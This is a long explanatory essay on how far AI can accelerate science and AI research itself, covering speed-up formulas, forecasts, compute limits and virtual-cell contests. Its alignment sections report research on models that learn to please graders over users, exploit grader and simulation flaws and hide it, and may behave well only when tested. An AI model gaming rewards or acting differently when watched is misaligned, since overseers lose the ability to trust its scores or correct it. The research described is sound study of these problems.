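Anthropic's study includes economic scenarios of this kind, which are based on assumptions and not meant as forecasts. In statistics and computer science, research output would be about twice its present level with current AI, and up to 15 or 16 times that level if AI did everything except physical work. By the formula, a limit of 16 would correspond to a field where physical work takes about 6% of the time. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) notes that laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry.

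### When the formula misleads

The formula gives too low a figure if AI reduces the number of experiments. Suppose that the laboratory half of the first case consists of 20 equally long experiments, and that better predictions let researchers reach the same result with five. Then the remaining time is

0.5/100 + 0.5 × 5/20 = 0.13

and the project is 7.7 times faster instead of 2, although no single experiment takes less time. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, expect methods that rank ideas before costly tests to be highly valuable for this reason. Crystallographers already save some work by starting from AlphaFold's predictions.

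This benefit depends on how well the ranking predicts real results. If the AI's five top-ranked candidates are no better than five chosen at random, researchers still need all 20 experiments. Tomašev and colleagues recommend simulations as filters but not replacements for experiments, because simulations are often crude approximations. AI agents are also good at finding flaws in a simulation that let them score well without solving the real problem.

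The formula can also underestimate the gain when steps overlap. The makers of the Covid-19 vaccines saved months by starting large trials and manufacture before earlier steps had finished. A scientist whose cells take three weeks to grow can work on another project in the meantime. Faster thinking may then let her complete many more projects a year, even if each still takes almost as long. But if those projects all need the same microscope, they will have to wait for it.

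However, the formula leaves out any new work that AI creates. If checking AI's output adds 10% of the original time to the first case, the speed-up falls from 2 times to about 1.7. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one system that generates a complete research paper for about $15 and another that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. It concludes that AI often produces plausible results faster than it can verify them, so other scientists may have to do the checking.

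Even good ideas can make a later step take longer. Tomašev and colleagues warn that if AI designs treatments for ever narrower groups of patients, each trial will have fewer people to recruit from and may take longer. The formula also measures time per attempt rather than time per success. If AI halves the length of a drug project but also halves the share of projects that succeed, a company running the same number of projects at once will produce new treatments at the same rate as before.

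## Does AI research itself work like routine engineering?

To test a new training method, AI researchers write code, run it on a cluster of chips and score the resulting model on benchmarks, sets of tasks with known answers. They don't have to grow cells or recruit patients. Scoring can take minutes, and unlike a chip design, a finished model needs no factory. If AI speeds up research most where tests are quick and cheap, it should speed up AI research more than most other fields. The improved AI could then speed up work on its successors. Scientists have speculated for decades about machines that improve themselves, as Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) note in *When AI Builds AI*.

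AI research does well on some of the four tests of routine engineering. Many of its methods transfer to new settings. The transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced for translation in 2017, now underlies models of text, images and sound. Ordinary practitioners can also do useful work, since any competent programmer can adapt a published model to a new task with standard software.

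Building a new leading model is much less routine. It depends on specialists who keep much of what they know secret, and outsiders can't tell how often such projects fail, because companies seldom publish unsuccessful training runs. Early evidence from InnovationEval, a test Owen describes in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, suggests that AI can't yet do this research alone. The last criterion for routine engineering is being able to predict a result before acting, and AI researchers have an unusually good tool for that.

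### Scaling laws as an off-line test

Training a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so researchers try their ideas on small models first. A scaling law is an equation, fitted to many small training runs, that predicts how a larger one will turn out. In 2022 DeepMind researchers trained more than 400 models and arrived at this one:

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training text. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens should have a loss of about 2.58. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 4,900 times as much computing to train and should have a loss of 1.94.

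Researchers can also use the equation to decide how to divide a computing budget between model size and training data. A model with 280 billion parameters trained on only 300 billion tokens takes a similar amount of computing, but its predicted loss is higher, at 1.99. DeepMind had already built this larger model, Gopher. When it trained the smaller one, Chinchilla, the smaller model did better on most benchmarks. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing.

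Small runs can also mislead. A scaling law published by OpenAI researchers in 2020 implied that a company with ten times as much computing should make its model about 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Under the 2022 law, both should grow by a factor of about 3.2. The 2020 law was wrong partly because of how the researchers had set up their small runs, and for two years companies built models too large for their training text.

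Even a correct forecast of the loss doesn't show what a model will be able to do. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones at judging whether a bet that happened to turn out badly had been sensible, until GPT-4 got nearly every answer right. Some training methods also help small models but lose their advantage in large ones, and researchers may find this out only from an expensive run. Small experiments in AI are therefore worse guides than simulations of digital circuits, though better than most animal models of disease.

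### Has AI sped up AI research?

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant acceleration of its AI research as a whole. Google's safety report on a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), adds that AI was automating some parts of the work but humans remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of DeepMind's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, and DeepMind attributed this to more computing and organisational investment.

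The next month DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Here the term means that AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Both statements could be true, because AI may do more of the work each year while the remaining problems get harder, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Still, a measured index is better evidence of the pace than a general remark in an interview.

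The best evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the company's internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the figures. On an index combining many benchmarks, progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

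Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the analysis of bottlenecks was among the redacted parts.

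There are also reasons to take the estimate seriously. METR accepted no payment from Anthropic, and Mowshowitz notes that its staff had not expected a substantial acceleration. Anthropic had said in August that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of that statement put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, the kind on which AI improves most easily, and the larger uncertainty is how far the speed-up carries over to other work.

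### Forecasts of automated AI research

METR's report was the biggest reason for a new forecast from the AI Futures Project, the group that published the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that progress at Anthropic is now 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. This is close to 1.74, or 2^0.8, the speedup from crediting AI with 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale.

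They all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Several methods produced similar dates for the superhuman researcher:

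| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July to September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend employees' own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only cases that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 (median) |

This agreement is weaker support than it looks because the methods rely on overlapping data, much of it from Anthropic. The group's forecasting record over the previous three months is another reason for caution. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) barely changed the group's forecast dates, and even the fastest version of its model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November. The group has not settled why the model was wrong. If the model missed something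 important, its forecast for 2027 could be wrong in either direction.

Another argument for early dates starts from mathematics, where AI advanced quickly because computers could check its answers. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. He had previously thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. The comparison with mathematics is reasonable for work such as making code run faster, which a computer can score at once. It is less convincing for a training method that researchers can judge only by training a very large model, since that ties up chips and may take months.

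### Can more researchers make up for scarce chips?

A company with millions of AI researchers would still have a limited number of chips on which to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that research labour and computing are each only as useful as the other allows. Researchers can't learn which ideas work without computing, and chips have nothing worth running without researchers. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

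progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

Here *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is the computing available for experiments. Doubling both doubles the rate of progress. If *C* stays fixed, a hundred times as much labour makes progress only 12.6 times as fast, and doubling the rate takes about 3.5 times as much labour.

Tadepalli used the formula to dispute METR's figure of 80%. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. If labour and compute both double, the extra labour multiplies progress by 1.46 and the extra compute by 1.37. Even if AI supplied all the extra labour, it would have directly caused only about 55% of the acceleration, and Tadepalli puts its share below 50%. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but compute for experiments can grow separately. Part of the disagreement is about what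 counts as AI's contribution, because the company might not have bought the extra compute if AI had not made its researchers more productive.

Greenblatt's formula sets no upper limit on progress, since enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. Economists use a more general version that allows for a limit:

progress = (0.55 × L^ρ + 0.45 × C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

*L* and *C* are now multiples of their present levels. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input replaces the other. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes Greenblatt's. The table keeps the number of chips fixed.

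| σ | Speed-up with 100 times the labour | Speed-up with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 times | 2.2 times |
| 0.8 | 6.6 times | 24 times |
| 1 | 12.6 times | No limit |
| 2 | 35 times | No limit |

When σ is 0.5, the result is the same as Amdahl's law gives for a project in which 45% of the time is fixed.

Nobody knows the value of σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using records of four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. When they counted the total computing available for research, σ was about 2.6, which would let AI researchers largely replace chips. When they measured computing relative to the size of the leading models, σ was about zero, which would make chips a hard limit. The first measure makes sense if small experiments are good enough, and the second if researchers have to test ideas at close to full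 size. Much of the dispute about chips is therefore about how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. The records can't settle it because the companies were hiring people and buying chips at the same time.

Better ideas can also save computing. If researchers learn to train an equally good model with half the computing, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality. AI researchers with good judgement could skip hopeless experiments and stop failing runs early. In principle, each saving could help them find the next one sooner, so that progress kept accelerating without new chips. But savings may get harder to find, and companies tend to use them to build larger models, so tests at full size still need as much computing as before.

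Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who has argued that computing will hold back automated research, expects a longer wait. In a November 2026 debate with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that neither considered this a huge difference. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but this isn't directly comparable to the AI Futures Project's date of 2027, because full automation includes physical work and a company could automate its AI research long before robots can do every job.

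### Research without a clear score

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Some of this work has a clear score, such as how often a model refuses to help build a weapon. But developers also need to know how a model will behave in untested situations, for example when it has more power or less supervision than before. If a model passes all 10,000 tests in a safety evaluation, its failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, but that estimate applies only to situations like those in the tests.

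Training can make the tests less informative. In reinforcement learning, a grader, which can be a person or a program, rewards the model. One model may learn to do what its users want, while another may learn to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what users want, the two models behave identically and get the same score.

Højmark and colleagues (2026), researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found a way to distinguish a model that tries to please its grader from one that tries to do what its users or developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, they took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run, taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and observed which it followed. Later versions sided with the grader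 more often, so reinforcement learning seems to have made the model more inclined to please its grader.

The result shows how a good score could become a poor guide to behaviour in real use, though the run included no safety training, so it doesn't show that released models behave this way. A model that has learned to score well with graders may behave well whenever it appears to be under test and differently elsewhere. Drug tests have many problems, but not this one, because a molecule acts on a mouse the same way whether or not anyone is grading it.

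If AI speeds up work with clear scores much more than work without them, models could gain capabilities faster than researchers learn to make them safe. Lifland and colleagues call for a slowdown partly because they think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher.

### Can alignment be made measurable?

Højmark and colleagues turned a vague worry about a model's motives into a quantity they could compare across stages of training. Their study is evidence that researchers can measure more of alignment than they used to.

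Researchers can also create problems whose answers they already know. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the programs that grade AI answers, and to hide that it was doing so. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could study the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. Like the CASP contest for protein structures, this was a blind test with a known answer, so researchers could see which methods worked.

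OpenAI researchers found a way to score another problem, how people might supervise AI that is more capable than they are. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns and colleagues, 2023), a weak model stood in for the human supervisor and labelled examples, often wrongly, to train a stronger one. The score was

share of gap recovered = (S − W) / (C − W)

where *W* is the weak model's accuracy, *S* is the strong model's accuracy after learning from those labels, and *C* is its accuracy after learning from correct ones. If these are 60%, 84% and 90%, the strong model has recovered 80% of the gap. The best method came close to that on standard language tasks, but the researchers recovered much less when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. With a score like this, AI agents can try many methods and keep the ones that work, as they do in other parts of AI research.

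But planted flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones, and a weak model makes different mistakes from a person. A score also becomes less useful if developers train on it, because the model may learn to pass that particular test. Keeping some tests out of training helps, but a company that releases only the models that pass will still tend to select for skill at passing tests. To find out how far to trust these tests, researchers would have to compare the scores with what models later do in real use, and so far they have few records to compare.

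## Can AI make a resistant field routine?

Ecology and clinical medicine also have too few records that link quick tests to real results. Such a shortage need not be permanent. Researchers developed vaccines against polio and yellow fever, for example, once they had better animal models. AI might cause similar changes elsewhere, but people disagree about how many and how soon.

### Amodei's five limits

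Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave an influential optimistic answer in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. These AIs would soon run short of other things they need, just as an air force with plenty of pilots can run out of planes. He lists five such limits.

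| Limit | Amodei's example | Record in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments on cells and animals take a fixed time | Automated laboratories ran more experiments at once, but single experiments got little faster |
| Need for data | Physicists can't choose between theories without more accelerator results | AI predicted RNA structures poorly, probably because few are known |
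| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can forecast a chaotic system far ahead | AI extended weather forecasts by about a day |
| Constraints from humans | The law requires clinical trials | Utah suspended rules on prescribing but kept doctors' checks |
| Physical laws | Computing requires a minimum amount of energy | No known exceptions |

The list describes the last two years well. But Amodei also expects intelligence to get around many of these limits over time, for example by developing cell tests to replace tests on live animals. He predicts that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years.

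His main argument is that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as a microscope or the gene editor CRISPR, drives more than half of progress in biology. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool.

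CRISPR is weaker evidence than it seems. Biologists recognized it as an immune system only in the mid-2000s, when they matched its sequences to those of viruses. They needed enough viral sequences to do this, so a lack of data caused part of the delay. Successful discoveries also don't show how many equally clever ideas failed.

Amodei blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on drugs that barely work. A drug with twice the effect needs a quarter as many patients, by the same rule used for cloud seeding. Better drugs would have shorter trials, unless the concern is a side effect that is rare or takes years to appear. But companies have to find such drugs first, and AI-enabled drugs from small companies have so far done no better than others in Phase II.

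*AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) adds the cost of infrastructure, such as a $10 billion telescope, to Amodei's list of limits. A critic in a LessWrong discussion, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, thinks Amodei takes the limits too seriously, because nobody can confidently rule out ways around most of them. That may be true, but it doesn't tell us how long finding them would take.

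### How quickly people adopt AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI's effects to come slowly even if its abilities grow quickly. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they compare AI to electricity. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to spread as other powerful technologies have, not because they expect its effects to be small. A company first has to turn a new capability into a useful product. People then have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws may have to change.

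AI can't overcome barriers to adoption just by improving its own design, since those barriers lie outside it. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in 2025 that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after their release. About 12% of American doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology.

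AI adoption in science has been uneven. European forecasters put an AI weather model into regular operation within about three years of the first competitive ones. They could compare its forecasts with the actual weather every day, so they soon knew how far to trust it. Chip engineers have been slower to integrate AI broadly, and Utah's AI prescribing pilot is still small. Slow adoption may be partly another result of poor tests.

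*AI is not normal technology*, a critique on LessWrong, accepts that adoption is slow where safety matters but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor still understate AI's impact. They admit they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, which they considered a distant prospect in 2025. METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before makes that judgement less secure, although faster AI research doesn't shorten a year-long drug trial.

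### More papers, less understanding

In their July 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that publishing more papers may hold science back, because researchers can read only so many and tend to stick to famous ones. The number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but by the measures the essay cites, progress stayed constant or slowed. For example, scientists rated Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s and the 1980s as about equally important. Narayanan and Kapoor compare using AI to write papers faster with adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the queue.

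They also worry that AI will make accurate predictions from wrong theories. Astronomers who believed that the planets circled the Earth predicted their positions well by adding small circles, called epicycles, to the orbits. This accuracy gave them little reason to change the theory. More recently, researchers trained an AI model on 10 million planetary orbits, and it predicted orbits very well without learning the law of gravity.

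The evidence that scientific progress has slowed is suggestive at best. One measure of "disruptive" papers that Narayanan and Kapoor cite fails to count AlphaFold as disruptive. Even if progress has slowed, the growth in the number of papers may not be the cause.

Later research supports part of their concern. Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* describes a study in which scientists who used AI published more, were cited more and won promotion sooner. But AI-assisted research covered a narrower range of topics. AI may not have caused these differences. AlphaFold2 seems to have had the opposite effect, because researchers did more work on little-studied proteins after its release.

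One reader objected that the essay is about AI much like that of July 2025, while the leaders it responds to were predicting very different systems. AI has since proved major theorems, but interpretation may be harder to automate. In *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, Walker cites an AI research system whose data analyses were accurate 85% of the time, but whose interpretations of the combined results were accurate 57.9% of the time.

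Routine engineering needs less understanding than science does, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that understanding is not the main goal in weather forecasting. Still, a good theory helps people recognize when a method is about to fail in a new setting.

### Models of cells

A resistant field could become more routine if researchers found better off-line tests, measured more of what matters, or designed products that work despite differences between settings. Biologists are trying to build a better test with the virtual cell, a program that predicts how a cell will respond to a drug or a genetic change. The non-profit Arc Institute runs an annual contest for these programs, the Virtual Cell Challenge, which it modelled on CASP, according to *Arc's Virtual Cell Initiative*. Experimenters reduce the activity of one gene at a time and measure how the activity of thousands of others changes, and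 teams have to predict those changes.

A simple baseline predicts the same average response to every disturbance. It can score well because cells react to many disturbances in similar ways. If the shared response accounts for 80% of the variation being scored, the baseline explains that 80% without distinguishing one gene's effect from another's. *VCBench* (2026) notes that simple methods match or beat complex ones in some settings, but that deep learning can do better on measures of gene-specific effects.

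For the 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge, Arc Institute generated data on 300,000 human stem cells, covering disturbances to 300 genes. More than 1,200 teams submitted results. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that the prediction models did not yet consistently outperform simple baselines. The scoring was also flawed, and LaPierre notes in *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge* that one leading entry was named "Leaderboard Hacker".

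The 2026 contest was harder. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that teams received no training set and had to predict how six cell lines would respond to disturbances, using models that had not been trained on disturbed cells from those lines. A model scored 0 if it did no better than predicting the average response, and 1 if it matched the real cells as well as a repeat experiment would. The median score among the 1,458 teams on the public leaderboard was 0.071, so at least half of the teams beat the average-response baseline, but the typical model was still much closer to that baseline than to a real experiment.

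One entry shows how AI can improve an off-line test. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that worked on the contest for 34 days, with a researcher sending short messages. The agents ran 4,550 experiments on their computers but could get only two official scores a day, so they needed their own test to choose what to submit.

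The agents' first test used cells similar to those in the training data. It overstated the official score threefold and correlated with it at only 0.24. Testing on stem cells unlike the training cells raised the correlation to 0.79. The agents later found that experimenters had counted about 54,000 RNA molecules in each stem cell, compared with 20,000 in each of the contest's cells. When the agents randomly discarded stem-cell counts to match the contest's level, the correlation reached 0.88.

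The entry's official score rose from 0.10 to 0.23 over the month. It scored 0.22 on the blind final test, which placed it in the top 13% of teams, at a cost of about $7,700. Wang and colleagues found that most large gains followed a better test or more frequent official scores rather than a new kind of model. This was a single campaign without a control, and the largest gain came after the researcher noticed that one of the six measures had been stuck at zero. The agents built and repaired the tests, but they needed official results from real cells to learn which tests to trust.

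Even a perfect virtual cell would only match experiments on cultured cells, which are poor guides to patients. Suppose that a model's predictions have a correlation of 0.8 with cell experiments, and that those experiments have a correlation of 0.4 with results in patients. If the two sets of errors are independent, the model's correlation with results in patients is

0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32

In Scannell and Bosley's model of drug screening, using such a program to choose the best of 100 million compounds gives a 29% chance of a good drug, compared with 32% from testing 1 million compounds on the real cells. The program could still be worth using because it is cheap, but it can't correct the flaws of the experiment it copies. Researchers need data from patients to do that.

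### Organ chips and simulated trials

Better models of human tissue could directly raise the correlation between lab results and results in patients. Organoids are small clumps of human cells that develop some of an organ's structure, and organ chips keep human cells alive in tiny channels of flowing liquid. In 2022 researchers at Emulate, which makes organ chips, reported a blind test of 27 drugs on a liver chip. The chip detected 87% of the drugs known to damage people's livers and raised no false alarms. AI can help design such models and interpret their results, but Emulate could check its chip only because some of the drugs had already harmed patients.

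Researchers can also simulate patients. Teams at the universities of Virginia and Padua built a simulator of type 1 diabetes with 300 virtual patients, whose blood sugar responds to meals and insulin. In 2008 the FDA accepted it in place of animal tests for programs that control insulin pumps, though companies still had to test the pumps in people. The simulator works because doctors can measure blood sugar easily and researchers had measured in detail how real people process it.

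Simulation can make a real trial smaller too. A model trained on earlier patients predicts how each participant would do without the drug, and researchers look for the drug's effect in the difference between prediction and outcome. If the predictions have a correlation of *r* with outcomes, the trial needs

(1 − r²) times as many patients

If a model's predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with patients' actual outcomes, a trial of 1,000 patients could shrink to 750. If the model predicts badly at a new hospital, researchers lose this benefit, but the comparison stays fair because they still assign patients at random.

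### Cheaper and larger measurement

Collecting more of the same data may not help. Suppose the features doctors record explain 10% of the differences in how patients respond to a drug. Records from a million patients would let researchers estimate that 10% very precisely, but the other 90% would remain unexplained until somebody measured something new. This may be why pooling several schizophrenia trials did not improve predictions.

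Cell biologists need data from more kinds of cell as well as from more cells. Wang and colleagues gave their agents measurements of about 14 million cells, but these came from only 30 contexts, such as cell lines. The agents found public datasets covering seven more contexts, and new data accounted for about 60% of one late improvement. Larger AI models, with up to 190 million parameters, did not replace the existing method.

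AI can also save ecologists much of the work of counting animals by identifying birds in sound recordings and mammals in photographs from automatic cameras. People still have to install and maintain the equipment, and a 20-year record of a wetland's recovery still takes 20 years to collect. Ecologists can instead compare wetlands restored at different times, but those wetlands may differ in other ways. Amodei expects AI to invent better instruments, and new ways of measuring could change these fields more than better analysis of existing records would.

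### Products that depend less on context

Chip designers made circuits dependable by restoring the signal at every stage, and some medical products also tolerate variation. Lenacapavir, a drug that prevents HIV, is injected twice a year, so people don't have to remember a daily pill. In a trial, none of the women who received it caught HIV, while 16 of the 1,068 given a standard daily pill did, largely because many did not take the pill regularly. Automatic insulin pumps measure blood sugar and adjust the dose to match, so nobody has to predict every meal.

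AI can help designers find such products by testing many designs under many simulated conditions. Designers then have to decide how much average performance to give up for reliability. Suppose one treatment helps 90% of patients in two regions but only 10% in a third region of the same size, while another helps 60% everywhere. The first is slightly better on average, at 63%, but a doctor in a new region could predict the result of the second much more confidently.

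A simulation helps only if its designers include the conditions that matter, such as the wet runway in the Lufthansa accident. Finding these conditions takes trials in varied places. This approach also helps ecologists less, because they can seldom standardize a wetland or shield it from its surroundings.

### Finding where a theory fails

Economics and psychology are patchwork sciences and may never have a single complete theory. Algorithms could still make them more dependable by finding where each partial theory fails. Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) developed a way to do this in *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* and tried it on expected utility theory. In that theory, people give each possible payoff a value, *u*, multiply that value by the payoff's probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total.

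In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais devised a famous counterexample. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. With payoffs in millions, the theory says that this choice implies

0.11 × u(1) > 0.10 × u(5) + 0.01 × u(0)

But many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million, which implies the opposite. No values of *u* can explain both choices. Examples like this eventually led to prospect theory, in which people exaggerate some differences in probability. A rise from 1% to 10% feels larger than one from 41% to 50%.

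Mullainathan and Rambachan automated the search for such examples, which they call anomalies:

1. They trained a small neural network on people's choices in 8,831 pairs of lotteries. It predicted choices in 1,000 other pairs better than expected utility theory did.
2. One program proposed new pairs of lotteries and used the network to predict what people would choose.
3. Another program looked for values of *u* that would explain those choices, and the first program kept adjusting the lotteries to make this harder.
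4. A separate search changed the lotteries in ways that should make no difference under the theory but that changed the network's prediction.
5. They kept only examples that no values of *u* could explain, provided that people prefer more money to less.

For lotteries with two payoffs, the search found 881 anomalies. In 753 of them, the network predicted that people would choose a lottery that was clearly worse. The other 128 were reversals like Allais's. Some belonged to a known family, while others fell into two categories that Mullainathan and Rambachan had not found in earlier research. In one of the new categories, people choose a safe option over a risky one, then switch to the risky one when the safe one improves and the risky one gets worse.

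They then tested 60 anomalies on 1,047 new participants, who had a chance of winning real money. In most categories, about 7–11% of choices violated the theory, compared with roughly 8–16% for famous anomalies in other experiments. Participants' occasional mistakes could explain some of the weaker results. The method found real but modest failures of the theory, and people still had to sort the anomalies into categories and work out what they meant.

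A researcher could use such a list to decide when one partial theory is good enough and when to use another, without having to unify the theories. The same approach might show doctors where a treatment rule is likely to fail. But the network learned from more than a million choices, and participants in the follow-up test earned only about $9,000 in total. Testing 60 suspected exceptions to a medical rule, by contrast, could take dozens of clinical trials.
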